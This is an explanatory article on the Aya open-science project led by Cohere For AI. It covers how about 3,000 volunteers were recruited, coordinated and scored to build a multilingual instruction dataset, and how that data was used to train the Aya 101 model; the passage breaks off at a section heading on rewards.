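# The founding of Cohere For AI's Aya project and how its volunteers were organised and credited

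## What was Aya, and how did it begin?

Aya was an open-science project to make large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work in more languages. Cohere For AI, the research lab of the Toronto company Cohere, led the project and paid for its computing. Most of the people who worked on it were volunteers. About 3,000 people in 119 countries signed up to write and correct examples for a model to learn from. The work began in January 2023, and the results came out on 13 February 2024, the date Cohere gives for its launch post.

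The project's best-known result is Aya 101, a model that follows requests in 101 languages. The project also produced the Aya Dataset, about 204,000 examples that people wrote or edited in 65 languages, and the much larger Aya Collection, 513 million examples in 114 languages, most of which came from templates or machine translation. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) also describes a set of test prompts and the Aya Annotation Platform, the website where the volunteers worked. The number 101 comes from mT5, the older model the team started from, which already covered 101 languages to some degree. Volunteers never produced enough examples in some of those languages. Many volunteers also joined for a few languages that were not on the list, such as Wolof.

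### Instruction tuning

In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of a language model's training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict missing words. The resulting model continues text well but is poor at doing what someone asks. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers usually address this with instruction tuning. They assemble pairs, each with a request (the prompt) and a good answer (the completion), and train the model further until it is likely to respond to such prompts with similar completions. With enough varied pairs, the model can also handle requests that weren't in its training data.

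One Malay prompt in the Aya Dataset is "Apakah nasi lemak?" ("What is nasi lemak?"). The completion paired with it describes a traditional Malay dish of rice cooked in coconut milk, sometimes with pandan leaves for scent, and lists the places where people eat it. A model trained on this pair learns a little about food, but mainly it learns what an answer in Malay looks like. Sara Hooker, the head of Cohere For AI, told VentureBeat in February 2024 that this kind of data was the "gold dust" added at the end of training.

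In 2023 most instruction data was in English. Two widely used datasets, Alpaca and P3, were entirely English, as was about 90% of the data Meta used to tune Llama 2. *The Aya Movement at a glance*, a Cohere For AI brochure about the project, gives the share of instruction datasets that are primarily English as 73%. Singh and colleagues write that existing datasets are "almost all" in English, though their own comparison does not fully support this. It includes xP3, which covered 46 languages and was 39% English, and Bactrian-X, which covered 52 and was 2% English. But xP3 was made by fitting existing datasets into templates with English instructions, and Bactrian-X relied on machine translation. Speakers of other languages had written hardly any instruction data themselves. The closest equivalent was OpenAssistant, a volunteer project with more than 13,500 contributors, but it had not set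 out to be multilingual, and 42.8% of its data was English.

Translation is a weak substitute for original writing, and the Aya team encountered two problems with it. The first was mistranslation. An English prompt asked which is a species of fish, "Bleak or Weary", and the translation program rendered the two options in Spanish as "discouraged" and "tired". The second problem is that even a perfect translation keeps the subject matter chosen by the people who wrote the original. When the team selected English prompts to translate for its tests, it rejected one asking why American football is called football when the players mainly use their hands.

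A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. In the classification that Singh and colleagues use, Basque is high-resource with about half a million speakers, while Hausa is low-resource with about 70 million.

### The problem as the founders put it

Cohere For AI (2023) wrote in its public call for volunteers that only 5% of the world's people speak English at home, yet 63.7% of "internet communication" is in English. (The call cites a chart of websites by language for this figure, so it probably measures what people publish online rather than how they talk to each other.) Models that learn from the web inherit this imbalance. Their developers then improve them mostly in the languages that already work, so speakers of other languages fall further behind. In *Prioritize Inclusion*, Hooker looked back on 2023 as a year in which the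 "rich got richer", and added that even when training data included languages of the Global South, the text in those languages was nearly always translated from English or another Western European language.

Speakers of languages that a model handles badly also pay more for a worse product. A model breaks text into units called tokens, and it breaks text in these languages into more of them, so the same sentence costs more to process and the answer takes longer.

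They also have little chance of fixing it themselves, because they lack both data and the computing power to train models. Singh and colleagues call this a "low-resource double bind". This part of the diagnosis predates Aya, and the phrase comes from the title of a 2021 paper on machine translation that Hooker wrote with Orevaoghene Ahia and Julia Kreutzer. Each shortage makes the other harder to overcome. A group with plenty of computing power can translate or generate data by machine, and a group with plenty of good data can make progress with a small model. Many speakers of low-resource languages can do neither, and according to the public call, even mobile data may be expensive or unavailable where they live.

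Speakers therefore supplied the writing for Aya, while the lab supplied the computing. The call set the aim of building a state-of-the-art multilingual model through instruction tuning, and promised to release the models, the training data and the data-collection tool to everyone. Releasing the data permanently eases the shortage of it, since anyone can reuse the examples. The release does much less for the shortage of computing, because people can use or adapt the finished model but still have to find the machines to train the next one. In Axios' *New AI polyglot launched to help fill massive language gap in field*, Hooker called the release "an important bandaid" for a problem that persisted.

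### From For AI to Aya

The lab grew out of For AI, a research collaboration that a group of friends, classmates and engineers started in 2017. According to Cohere Labs, as the lab has been called since April 2025, For AI was meant to let enthusiasts at the start of their careers work with experienced researchers. Two of its founding members, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, later co-founded Cohere. In June 2022 the company revived the group as Cohere For AI, this time with a budget. VentureBeat reported then that the lab would be a non-profit that depended on Cohere for money and resources but was formally separate from it, to protect the lab's independence.

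Gomez and another co-founder of Cohere, Nick Frosst, invited Hooker to run it. She came from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. She was used to organising skilled volunteers, having founded Delta Analytics, a non-profit through which data scientists and engineers volunteer for other non-profits. She was also used to moving between languages, as she grew up in Mozambique, Eswatini, Kenya and Liberia, and went to a middle school in Mozambique where all the lessons were in Portuguese. She told Fortune (2025) that growing up in Africa had made the need for models in more languages obvious.

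That recollection dates from after Aya's success, and languages were not part of the lab's launch announcement. In the announcement, Cohere For AI (2022) promised fundamental research and a community open to people far from the usual research centres, and Hooker spoke of changing "how, where, and by whom research is done". The community existed before the Aya project. It was loosely organised, and much of its activity took place on the chat platform Discord. *An inspiring open science journey to remember* (2024) is by a volunteer who had joined the server as a final-year undergraduate and visited only occasionally.

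The lab says in its brochure that Aya came out of this community. By its account, members around the world were keen from January 2023 to make use of their diversity, and the result was a project to speed up multilingual AI. The brochure does not say who first proposed the project. The lab wrote it after Aya had become a family of models, and a lab that prides itself on its community has reason to tell the story this way.

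Who did what on Aya is clearer than who first proposed it. Hooker headed the lab that led the project and paid for the computing, and her earlier research had helped to define the problem. Community members did much of the building. Shivalika Singh, Freddie Vargus and Daniel D'souza, the first three names on the dataset paper, all give the community as their affiliation. The lab looked for regional coordinators among people already active in its projects or in other open-science work. Hooker told VentureBeat that nobody had known at the start how enormous the project would become.

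Aya means "fern" in Twi, a language of Ghana. The public call described the fern as a symbol of endurance and resourcefulness. In the later dataset paper, Singh and colleagues added defiance, "like a fern growing in barren conditions".

### The timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Friends, classmates and engineers start For AI |
| 14 June 2022 | Cohere For AI opens, with Hooker as its head |
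| January 2023 | Aya begins in the lab's open-science community |
| 8 May 2023 | A future volunteer sees a message on the lab's Discord server and fills in a sign-up form |
| 5 June 2023 | The lab publishes its call for volunteers |
| June to about December 2023 | Sinhala speakers write and edit examples on the platform |
| 13 February 2024 | The lab releases the model and the data |

The public call dates from 5 June 2023. The project's website gives the date as "05/06/2023", which is 6 May in American notation, but Cohere Labs lists the post under 5 June, and the call cites web pages consulted on 30 May. Recruitment had started before the call. One volunteer, who later wrote *An inspiring open science journey to remember*, answered the Discord message in May because knowing the language seemed to be the only requirement. In June, the volunteer was asked by email to help as a Language Ambassador,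 who finds and supports the contributors for one language.

Accounts of Aya differ on whether it took a year or eight months because some count the whole project and others count only the period in which volunteers contributed examples. The call already described a "yearlong" initiative, and about thirteen months passed between January 2023 and the release. Singh and colleagues give no calendar dates for the eight months. The Sinhala volunteers worked for seven months, from June to roughly the end of December, so the platform presumably opened a little earlier or closed a little later.

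The remaining months went on work that volunteers would not have seen. Before they started, this meant building the platform and loading it with about a million machine-translated pairs for them to correct. Most of the pairs that the Sinhala speakers found there in June made little sense. After the contributions were in, the team assembled the final dataset and finished the model. The dataset paper sometimes blurs the distinction between the annotation period and the whole project. For instance, it says that only a small fraction of annotators stayed for the entire "year-long project", although by its own count annotation lasted only eight months.

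### Two forerunners and a protest

Similar projects came before Aya. In 2020 Masakhane, a community of researchers working on African languages, published translation data for 30 of them. It had made the data through participatory research, in which the people a technology concerns help to make it and have some say in how. Singh and colleagues describe Aya as "very much in the spirit" of such efforts and say the main difference is that Aya was global, while the earlier projects were regional. Translators also work from a sentence someone else has written, whereas an Aya volunteer writing a new example had to think of both the question and the answer. This left far more room for local subjects, but also for one person's interests to influence the data.

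The other forerunner, the BigScience workshop, began in 2021 and is the closer match in scale. Researchers from many countries worked in the open to build BLOOM, a large language model that generates text in 46 languages, and the dataset used to train it. Aya kept the international network and the open release, but it tuned an existing model instead of pre-training a new one, which was the most expensive step. The effort this saved could go into instruction data, which multilingual projects had mostly neglected. Aya also recruited more widely than BigScience, which was a collaboration of researchers. Aya's public call invited teachers, linguists and "everyday citizens", and did not require anyone to be an AI expert.

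The founders' largest claim, made in Cohere For AI's brochure, is that Aya is "as much a protest against how research is done" as a technical contribution. They argue that most breakthroughs have come from a small set of labs and countries, and that Aya began from the "revolutionary premise" of working with independent researchers, engineers, linguists and language enthusiasts worldwide. The complaint seems sincere, since Hooker was already making it at the lab's launch, months before Aya existed. The premise is harder to call revolutionary given the precedents of Masakhane and BigScience. "Protest" is also a slightly odd word for a project that an AI company's own lab led and paid for, although without that lab's computing there would have been no Aya model to train on the volunteers' examples.

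## Who took part, and who coordinated them?

In its brochure, Cohere For AI describes Aya as the work of "over 3,000 independent researchers across 119 countries". The exact figure is 2,997, and it counts everyone who registered on the Aya Annotation Platform. Singh and colleagues explain that participants only had to be proficient in a language, so calling them all researchers is generous. New users gave their country, age range, gender, dialects and the languages they spoke fluently, and could then contribute in those languages, apparently without taking a test.

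*Global MMLU* (2024), a later paper on testing models in many languages, is imprecise in crediting 3,000 contributors with collecting data in 114 languages. The mostly machine-made Aya Collection covers 114 languages, but the volunteers' own examples cover 65.

### How many people contributed

Registering did not commit anyone to writing anything. Singh and colleagues do not state how many people have work in the final dataset, but they report an average of 24.75 annotators per language. Across 65 languages, that gives a rough estimate of 1,609 people. This should be an upper limit, because it counts anyone who worked in two languages twice. Working in two languages may have been common, since 95 of the 130 English annotators were writing in a second language. The estimate assumes that the average covers the 65 languages. If it covers 71 entries, with dialects and scripts counted separately,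 the upper limit rises to about 1,757.

A more direct count is possible from the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. Singh and colleagues published an anonymous table there with demographic information "for each annotator", which has 1,456 rows. If each row is one person, about half of those who registered have work in the dataset. Either method may miss people who only rated other people's examples, or who wrote in a language that had too few examples for release.

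These people contributed on five days on average, usually soon after joining, and many wrote only one or two examples. The median language had 15 annotators, but Sindhi and Zulu each had only one, who did all the writing and editing. The Zulu ambassador is also on the lab's list of its highest-scoring contributors, and was quite possibly the only Zulu annotator.

### Who they were

India had the most registered users, 346, or nearly 12% of the total. Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan had one each. These figures are by country of residence, so a Sinhala speaker living in the United States counts toward the US total. More than two-thirds of users were between 18 and 35. About 68.1% identified as male and 28.5% as female.

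Singh and colleagues do not explain why the group was so young and so male, but a major reason was probably the way the news spread. The project started on a chat server for people interested in machine learning. Cohere For AI also lists nine partner organisations that hosted events, supplied resources or publicised the project. At least five were universities, colleges or student clubs, among them a computing faculty in Malaysia and two Google student developer clubs in India. Four of the nine were Indian, which may also help to explain India's lead. Older people without a technical background were welcome too, but much less likely to hear about Aya. Some older people did take part through their families, including the grandparents of more than one contributor.

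Logging in was another barrier to taking part, because users at first needed a Discord account. The project had grown up on Discord, but the service is inaccessible in some countries and little used in others, and having to open an account put people off. When the team added Google sign-in, registrations jumped and users joined from several new countries. The team had also built the site to work on phones, and 46% of users reached it through a mobile browser. Singh and colleagues attribute this high share to the importance of phones in the Global South.

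### From the core team to the contributors

A core team built the platform, trained and tested the model, and coordinated the regions. The brochure names 42 members, of whom it lists 14 as affiliated with Cohere or its lab and 16 with the lab's open-science community. Nearly all the others came from universities, other companies or research institutes. Staff were therefore a minority, although they could presumably spend more of their working week on Aya.

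Six Regional Leads, all volunteers, ranked below the core team. The lab invited them from among people already active in open science and required only that they come from the region they would lead. Europe and Latin America had two leads each, while Africa and Asia had one each. Their main decision was whom to appoint as Language Ambassadors. They then helped the ambassadors find contributors and keep them interested.

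The number of leads in a region bore little relation to how much the region contributed. Asia accounted for 58.8% of contributions and Africa for 27.4%. Europe had 42 of the 101 languages on the original list, more than any other region, yet Europe, Latin America and the rest of the world together supplied only 13.8%. Singh and colleagues call for more research into the reasons. Among other explanations, they suggest that people may give more time when they think existing technology serves their language badly. That would fit the European figures, since chatbots already worked fairly well in many of the region's larger languages.

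The project had 84 Language Ambassadors over its lifetime. Each needed native fluency in the language they represented. Besides recruiting, ambassadors chose sources of existing data and caught mistakes that an outsider would miss, such as a language the team had assigned to the wrong region. Some languages had two ambassadors and others had none. The brochure names only 61, perhaps because the 84 include people who left. The Armenian ambassador, who had to drop out, is not listed.

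Contributors decided how much to do, which of their languages to work in, and what to write about, though the team asked them to focus on languages other than English.

These roles overlapped. Fifteen of the 61 named ambassadors were also on the core team, including Irem Ergun, a Cohere employee who represented Turkish. People could become ambassadors partway through the project. More experienced researchers informally mentored newer ones.

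### What an ambassador did all week

According to Aya's *Language Ambassador Guide*, an online handbook, a new ambassador watched an introductory video, filled in a contact form and checked that they could get into the right Discord channels. They then looked for contributors, first among friends and colleagues and then on social media, preferably with posts and tutorials in their own language.

The handbook recommends holding a demonstration every week or two, because people often like the idea of Aya when they first hear of it but have no time just then, and it helps to give them a later date. Ambassadors could follow their language's progress on a dashboard and set weekly targets. The handbook also advises them to thank people publicly, even for a handful of contributions, and to challenge the most active contributors to reach the next milestone. Collection was to run until the end of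 2023, but the handbook tells ambassadors to aim for the end of October in case something went wrong.

In *An inspiring open science journey to remember*, the Sinhala group's ambassador, for example, recalls agreeing to what sounded like a weekly meeting and some publicity. Contributions came in steadily from June, but by the end of September the group realised it was going too slowly to reach its target of 5,000 edited examples and 4,000 new ones. The ambassador began to chart progress, and four other volunteers publicised the project. Three of the four were apparently the people the lab credits with leading the effort at a partner organisation, the Rotaract Club (a youth service club) of the University of Moratuwa in Sri Lanka. The group passed its target over the next three months, although by the handbook's timetable it should have been nearly finished by the end of September.

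Ambassadors also relied on the lab's staff. The handbook repeatedly refers them to "Madeline", evidently Madeline Smith of Cohere For AI, who could fix their Discord access, make graphics for them and set up video calls on the organisation's paid account.

### Discord and the meetings

Most of the coordination happened on Discord. The project's server had general channels for introductions, questions and announcements, a channel for each region and each language, and separate channels for ambassadors. People in different time zones could read and reply when it suited them. If speakers of a language preferred WhatsApp or Facebook, their ambassador could set up a group there instead.

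The organisers also held five kinds of online meeting, which Singh and colleagues describe in an appendix.

| Meeting | How often | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Regional Leads and Language Ambassadors | Weekly | Ambassadors asked questions and traded ideas for keeping contributors active |
| Introduction for new contributors | Weekly | Organisers showed good and bad examples, and newcomers submitted their first few on the spot |
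| Regional Leads | Every two weeks | Leads compared progress and made decisions for the following week |
| Technical update | Monthly | The team reported on the platform and the data, and anyone could give feedback |
| Single language | Weekly or every two weeks | An ambassador and contributors wrote examples together |

The single-language meetings also served people who could not attend the weekly introduction because of their time zone. So many contributors probably dealt mainly with the ambassador and a small group of people who spoke their language.

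### What counts as a language

Contributors sometimes disagreed with the coordinators about whether something was a separate language or a regional dialect. Singh and colleagues mention this but don't say which languages were involved or how the disagreements ended. They mattered because people chose from a list of languages when they signed up, so the list determined whether they could contribute in what they spoke at home.

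The team let people contribute in several Arabic dialects because many speakers were eager to. The published data labels Moroccan, Egyptian, Najdi, Ta'izzi-Adeni and South Levantine Arabic separately from Standard Arabic, but all six count as one language in the headline total of 65.

Other language categories stayed broad. Portuguese has a single label, although the European and Brazilian forms differ in grammar, spelling and vocabulary. Malay has no contributions in the regional dialects common in some Malaysian states. Users could state their dialect when they registered, but only 6.6% did. The team also kept languages separate in the data to make it easier to classify and reuse, even though multilingual people often mix languages within a conversation.

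The team mostly left questions of style to the contributors. Many languages have formal and informal ways of addressing someone, and contributors followed the habits of their own community. If they were unsure, the team asked them to imagine the voice they would expect a chatbot to have.

### War and power cuts

Work on Burmese began with 35 motivated volunteers, but contributions suddenly stopped and the volunteers withdrew because of the fighting in Myanmar. Singh and colleagues write that civil war "broke out", but they probably mean that it escalated, because the country had been at war since the 2021 coup. There were already enough Burmese examples to keep the language in the Aya Dataset. Armenian was not included. Its ambassador had left because of a conflict in Armenia, though it is hard to know whether the language would otherwise have reached the minimum of 50 examples.

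Power cuts and unreliable internet caused smaller, more frequent interruptions, and some volunteers had to leave video meetings early. Recordings of the monthly meetings and written discussion on Discord would have helped them catch up, but could do little for a language whose few active volunteers had all stopped at once. The project had a median of 15 annotators per language, so many languages were vulnerable to this.

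### How democratic was it?

Singh and colleagues call their approach "decentralized and democratic", in contrast to the rigid hierarchies of universities and company labs. "Decentralized" is a fair description, because ambassadors ran their own recruitment and chose sources for their languages, and contributors chose their own subjects.

The word "democratic" is harder to justify, because Singh and colleagues describe no votes or elections. Cohere For AI invited the Regional Leads, who selected the ambassadors. The core team decided how the platform worked, what a good example looked like and how to score contributors. It also took its list of priority languages from mT5. Cohere For AI had said openly in its public call that it was leading the project.

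Masakhane, the community working on African languages, gave participants more control over the choice of languages than Aya did. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) describes how 33 of its participants each picked the language pairs they wanted translation systems for. By then Masakhane had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries, so it was smaller than Aya but still sizeable. The comparison is a little unfair because one person can pick a language pair without affecting anyone else's, whereas Aya was making a single model for everybody, and somebody had to decide what went into it. That is a good reason for having a central team, but it doesn't explain why volunteers had no formal part in choosing the team or its priorities.

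The volunteers had influence. Wolof got into the dataset because enough people wrote in it, and the Arabic dialects got their own labels for much the same reason. Volunteers could also stop at any time, which gave the organisers a strong incentive to listen. But the lab had the staff and the computing power, and could have carried on without any particular volunteer.

The lab's community still works in a similar way. On its welcome page for members, *This is where all the magic happens*, Cohere Labs invites them to propose and lead their own programmes. If there is enough interest, the proposer becomes a "Community Lead" and gets help from the lab's staff.

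### The ambassadors for Aya Expanse

In 2024 the lab reused the title of Language Ambassador for a different job. It invited 110 ambassadors from 45 countries to help before the launch of Aya Expanse, a newer family of models. According to Cohere For AI, they tested the model in their languages and told their communities about it. At least five had also been ambassadors for the first model.

The change followed from the lab's decision to take much of the new models' training material from other language models. The team collected answers from several of them and kept the best, so it had less need for ambassadors to recruit hundreds of people to write examples and more need for fluent speakers who could spot the model's mistakes. Testing before release gave these ambassadors a chance to influence the finished product, which the first group had done mainly through the data.

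Aya Expanse covers 23 of the larger languages, together spoken by about half of the world's population. It does not cover Sinhala, Wolof or Malagasy, although Malagasy speakers had contributed 14,597 examples to the Aya Dataset, more than speakers of any other language.

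## How did volunteers' work become a dataset, and how good was it?

Volunteers on the Aya Annotation Platform could write a new example, edit an existing one, or rate someone else's edit. Singh and colleagues linked the three tasks so that, ideally, three people would handle each example. The idea comes from find-fix-verify, an older crowdsourcing method in which different people spot a problem, fix it and check the fix.

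### One example, three people

The data card, a summary sheet the team published with the dataset, includes a sample entry in English. The prompt is "What day is followed by Saturday?" and the completion is "Saturday is followed by Sunday." The right answer is Friday, unless the writer meant to ask which day comes after Saturday. It isn't clear whether a volunteer submitted this pair, but it is useful for showing how the platform was meant to catch mistakes.

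The first volunteer wrote both the question and the answer. The guidelines called for correct spelling and grammar, a clear instruction, and a correct answer in full sentences. They also ruled out text from other language models, but Singh and colleagues don't describe any way of checking for it.

The pair then joined the pool of examples for editing, where a second speaker of the language gave it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. An editor who was unhappy with the pair rewrote it, for instance by changing the answer to "Friday is followed by Saturday." The team also encouraged editors to add detail, because many existing answers were only a word long.

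A third volunteer saw the old and new versions, along with the editor's name, and rated the new one from 1 ("much worse") to 5 ("much better"), with 3 meaning no noticeable difference. For any rating below 5, the reviewer could edit the pair again and explain the rating in a comment box. The scale measured improvement rather than quality, so turning nonsense into a passable sentence could earn a 5, while a careful correction to an already excellent answer might earn a 4. Showing the editor's name probably made reviewers less impartial, especially in languages where a handful of people met every week.

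An example could also start life in an existing dataset. The editing pool held about a million pairs that the team had translated with NLLB, a translation model that covers about 200 languages. Singh and colleagues write that they took 100 random examples from each of 19 datasets for each of 114 languages and dialects. (That makes only about 217,000, so there was presumably more to the selection.)

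*On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (2024) warns that NLLB tends to skip sentences when translating paragraphs and to add invented content when translating short phrases such as names and dates. The Aya team avoided the skipping by translating one sentence at a time. The invented content was harder to avoid, since the average answer in five of the translated datasets is 15 characters or shorter. This may partly explain why the Sinhala volunteers found so much nonsense in June.

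### Points, the leaderboard and the bot

Volunteers earned two points for each original example and up to three for an edit: one for rating the pair, one for changing the prompt and one for changing the completion. Editing both parts of someone else's example therefore earned more than writing a new one, and giving a thumbs-up without editing presumably earned one point for a few seconds' reading.

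A public leaderboard ranked contributors by day, by week and over the whole project. Visitors could filter it by language, so someone far behind the overall leader could still come first in Igbo or Nepali. Every day a bot on the project's Discord server posted a message tagging the top ten scorers and listing each region's total and the number of days left. The organisers added short challenges and sprints, and people who reached certain totals earned rewards.

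All this encouraged people to do more work, but they earned points regardless of its quality. Halfway through the project, the team introduced a second measure.

### The Aya Score

The new ranking formula combined the amount of a person's work with other contributors' opinions of it:

Aya Score = max(0, Q − 3) × edits + (share of originals approved) × originals

Q is the average rating, from 1 to 5, that reviewers gave the person's edits. The "max" sets the first part to zero if the average is 3 or lower. The share approved is the proportion of thumbs-up among the person's originals that had received a vote.

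A contributor who made 200 edits with an average rating of 4.2 and wrote 300 originals, 80% of them approved, would score 480 (1.2 × 200 = 240 for the edits, plus 0.8 × 300 = 240 for the originals). A contributor who made 1,000 edits with an average rating of 3.5 and wrote no originals would score 500 (0.5 × 1,000) and rank higher, although their average edit was barely an improvement.

This is a little more reasonable than it looks. When reviewers had rated every edit, the first part of the formula subtracted 3 from each rating and added up the results. An edit rated "much better" added two, one that made no difference added nothing, and one rated "worse" took one away. The contributor with 1,000 edits had made many small improvements, and some credit for that seems fair. But the formula was more lenient with originals. A rejected original left the score unchanged, so there was no penalty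 for hastily writing hundreds in the hope that some would pass. The formula also applied the approved share to all of a person's originals, even if reviewers had checked only a few. Eight thumbs-up out of ten votes would have valued 300 originals at 240.

After the team introduced the score, the number of contributions rose, and so did the length of completions, which Singh and colleagues call "a marked uptick". It is hard to know how much of this the score caused, because no control group carried on with points alone. The team was also urging people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and at least one group, Sinhala, began its own drive for contributions at the end of September, which may have been around the same time.

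Longer answers aren't necessarily better. There was a weak positive correlation (0.27) between an example's length and its approval rate, and this may partly reflect the guidelines, since voters had read in them that good answers come in full sentences.

### What went into the dataset

The released dataset contains every original in a language with at least 50 contributions. It also contains edits that changed at least five characters across the prompt and completion combined. The team measured changes by Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the old text into the new. Correcting the answer about Saturday takes eight such changes, so that edit would qualify. Fixing a single typo usually would not, but adding "Yes, " before an answer would, since the space counts as a character. The rule is stricter in Chinese, where five characters can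 be a whole phrase.

| Where the examples came from | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 138,844 | 68.0% |
| Edits of Aya originals | 43,641 | 21.4% |
| Edits of templated datasets | 11,013 | 5.4% |
| Edits of machine-translated datasets | 7,757 | 3.8% |
| Edits of xP3 | 2,859 | 1.4% |
| Total | 204,114 | 100% |

Fewer than 1% of the million translated pairs ended up in the dataset as edited examples, and two-thirds of all edits were to other volunteers' writing. This was a good result for a project that wanted local subjects and natural language, and it happened even though the points system awarded more points for a full edit than for an original example.

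Peer review affected people's scores and produced many improved versions, but it did not keep bad examples out, because the rules set no minimum rating. An original that received only thumbs-down still entered the dataset, and if someone corrected it, the corrected version went in as a separate example. If the Saturday pair had gone through the whole process, the dataset would contain both the wrong answer and the right one. The 43,641 edits of Aya originals all revise examples that are also in the dataset, so without them the total would be nearer 160,000.

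The data card credits the dataset to 2,007 contributors from 110 countries, about a thousand fewer people than registered on the platform. The figure might include only people who contributed something, but it could equally be a misprint, since the project's table of annotators has only 1,456 rows.

### How good were the examples?

The best evidence on quality comes from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. On average, 81% of votes on Aya originals were positive, compared with about 50% for xP3, the older multilingual dataset built from templates. The translated datasets were all above 50%. Singh and colleagues included only the 40 datasets with at least 20 votes.

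The voters were Aya's own contributors, comparing their project's work with work from elsewhere. They had also just learned from Aya's guidelines what a good example looks like. Many xP3 answers are a single word or a short label, which contributors following the guidelines were supposed to improve. xP3 was therefore likely to get a low mark whatever its other merits. The 81% is more informative by itself, because it means that even sympathetic readers gave a thumbs-down about one time in five.

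In the brochure heading above these votes, Cohere For AI claims that the Aya Collection surpasses earlier multilingual datasets in quality. But the 81% applies to the volunteers' originals, a tiny part of what the lab released.

Some problems were too basic for an approval rate to capture. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic without understanding the format. Each pair consisted of the beginning of a text and its continuation, rather than a request and an answer. This is close to the training a model already gets in pre-training, so it does little to improve its ability to follow requests. An opening line such as "Complete the following partial extract of text" would have fixed the problem. Nobody seems to have told the contributor in time, despite the weekly introductions and the examples of good work. If all the contributions were originals, they would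 have earned 7,368 points under the first scoring system. Singh and colleagues concede that some examples in the wrong format probably reached the final dataset.

The platform also had no flag for toxic or offensive text, and no way to move an example filed under the wrong language. Singh and colleagues say nobody reported hateful or offensive text during the eight months of annotation, and they consider the risk low because so many people were reviewing one another's work. The lack of reports is some evidence that such text was rare, since reviewers could have complained in the comment box, but it would be stronger evidence if the platform had had a flag. The team also doesn't claim that somebody checked every entry.

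### Uneven across languages, and within them

Most contributions came from Asia and Africa, an imbalance that arguably suits a project about neglected languages. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the model itself, reports that 56.2% of the human examples used in training were in low-resource languages, compared with 13.6% of xP3x, an enlarged version of xP3 that made up most of the training material.

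The number of examples varies widely by language. Malagasy has the most, with more than three times as many as English, while Kurdish has only 79. A developer could do something useful with the Malagasy examples alone, but the Kurdish set is too small to be of much use beyond adding Kurdish to the list of 65 languages.

Within many languages, a few people did most of the work. In 12 of them, five people or fewer wrote and edited every example. Zulu and Sindhi each had only one contributor. One person can still write good examples, but nobody else edited these, and nobody else reviewed them unless someone joined only to rate. Malagasy was among the languages where the work was most widely shared, along with Tamil, Nepali, Hindi, English and Portuguese, so its lead did not come from one very active contributor.

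With so few writers, the choice of subject could depend on one person's interests. The Telugu ambassador told a Toronto newspaper that the group had included as many Sathakams, traditional poems that are part of schooling in Telugu, as it could find. Chatbots knew little about the form, so the poems filled a gap, but a different group might have contributed recipes or legal advice instead. Singh and colleagues also worry that the French examples might cover France thoroughly and neglect Québec, Togo and Senegal. They did not measure this, and one of the French examples they print is about an Acadian writer from eastern Canada.

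### How much did the human examples count in training?

The Aya Dataset has about 0.04% as many examples as the Aya Collection, which has 513 million. This slightly understates the volunteers' contribution, because fluent speakers also wrote many of the templates, and one template can produce thousands of examples. Templates are fill-in-the-blank instructions that turn an existing dataset into prompts and completions.

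Üstün and colleagues gave the human examples far more weight in training than their share of the data. They had to drop Wolof because mT5 had not been pre-trained on it, so the model was not trained on the Wolof volunteers' work, although it remains in the dataset. That left about 199,500 human examples in a pool of 203 million. The team could train the model on only 25 million examples, counting repeats, and tried three mixtures.

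| Mixture | Human examples | Templated | Translated | Times each human example appeared | Average score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More human | 25% | 30% | 45% | about 31 | 73.9% |
| More templates | 20% | 50% | 30% | about 25 | 75.1% |
| More translation | 10% | 20% | 70% | about 13 | 73.9% |

The team chose the mixture with more translated data for the final model, so the volunteers' examples made up a tenth of the data sampled for instruction tuning, about 100 times their share of the pool.

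Üstün and colleagues write that the mixture with the most human data generally had the lowest average scores of the three. They attribute this to the dataset's small size rather than its quality, because a model that sees the same example more than 30 times may start to memorise it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The differences were also often small. On the unseen tasks, for example, this mixture tied with the one they chose.

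Those tasks mostly involve picking the right option from a list, and one would expect human writing to help more with open-ended requests. On open-ended requests, the mixture with more translation beat the one with more templates by 47% to 31%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Üstün and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the mixture with the most human data. But in a separate experiment that introduced the sources one after another, they found that adding the human examples improved the model's open-ended answers.

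Professional reviewers found that the final model made grammatical mistakes, particularly in Russian and Serbian, and sometimes chose odd words. Üstün and colleagues suspect that translation errors in the training data were largely responsible. The dataset paper gives some support for this. When professional editors checked 200 machine-translated test prompts in each of six languages, they changed 41% of the Arabic prompts and 86.5% of the Russian ones. More human examples would probably have improved the model, but showing it the existing ones more often was no substitute.

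### What outsiders have made of the data

Singh and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of their paper at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024. But referees judge a paper's methods and claims, and can't reasonably be expected to read 204,114 examples in 65 languages. An independent audit would require fluent speakers with no connection to Aya to grade a random sample in each language. Three later papers touch on the data, but none includes such an audit.

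Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) make the most critical remark, in *Multi-SFT*. They call Aya the broadest multilingual effort so far, but say that it has "limited per-language depth" and that its machine-made parts vary in quality. They had a reason to look for faults, since they were introducing a competing dataset, but both points agree with the Aya team's own figures. Baiamonte and colleagues also trained nine models with and without a large batch of extra data, most of it from the Aya Collection, and four of the nine did better without it. The test covered five European languages and the examples were mostly machine-made, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the volunteers' writing.

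*MURI* (2024), which also presents a new dataset, is more positive about Aya's data. It reports "impressive" results from training models in single low-resource languages on up to 15,000 Aya examples. Adding its own dataset improved the results further in every language except Slovak. The Aya examples probably came from the wider Collection, since no language in the human-made dataset has as many as 15,000.

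According to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), the developers of Lucie, an open model released that year, used Aya's human-made examples in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish and classed them as data written by people. They seem to have accepted Aya's description of how the examples were made, as most users of a public dataset would.

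## What did contributors receive, and was the exchange fair?

Aya's volunteers worked without pay. The most productive received certificates and clothing, a couple of hundred people were named in a brochure, and 33 became authors of the dataset paper. Most of those 33 had helped run the project.

### Certificates and T-shirts

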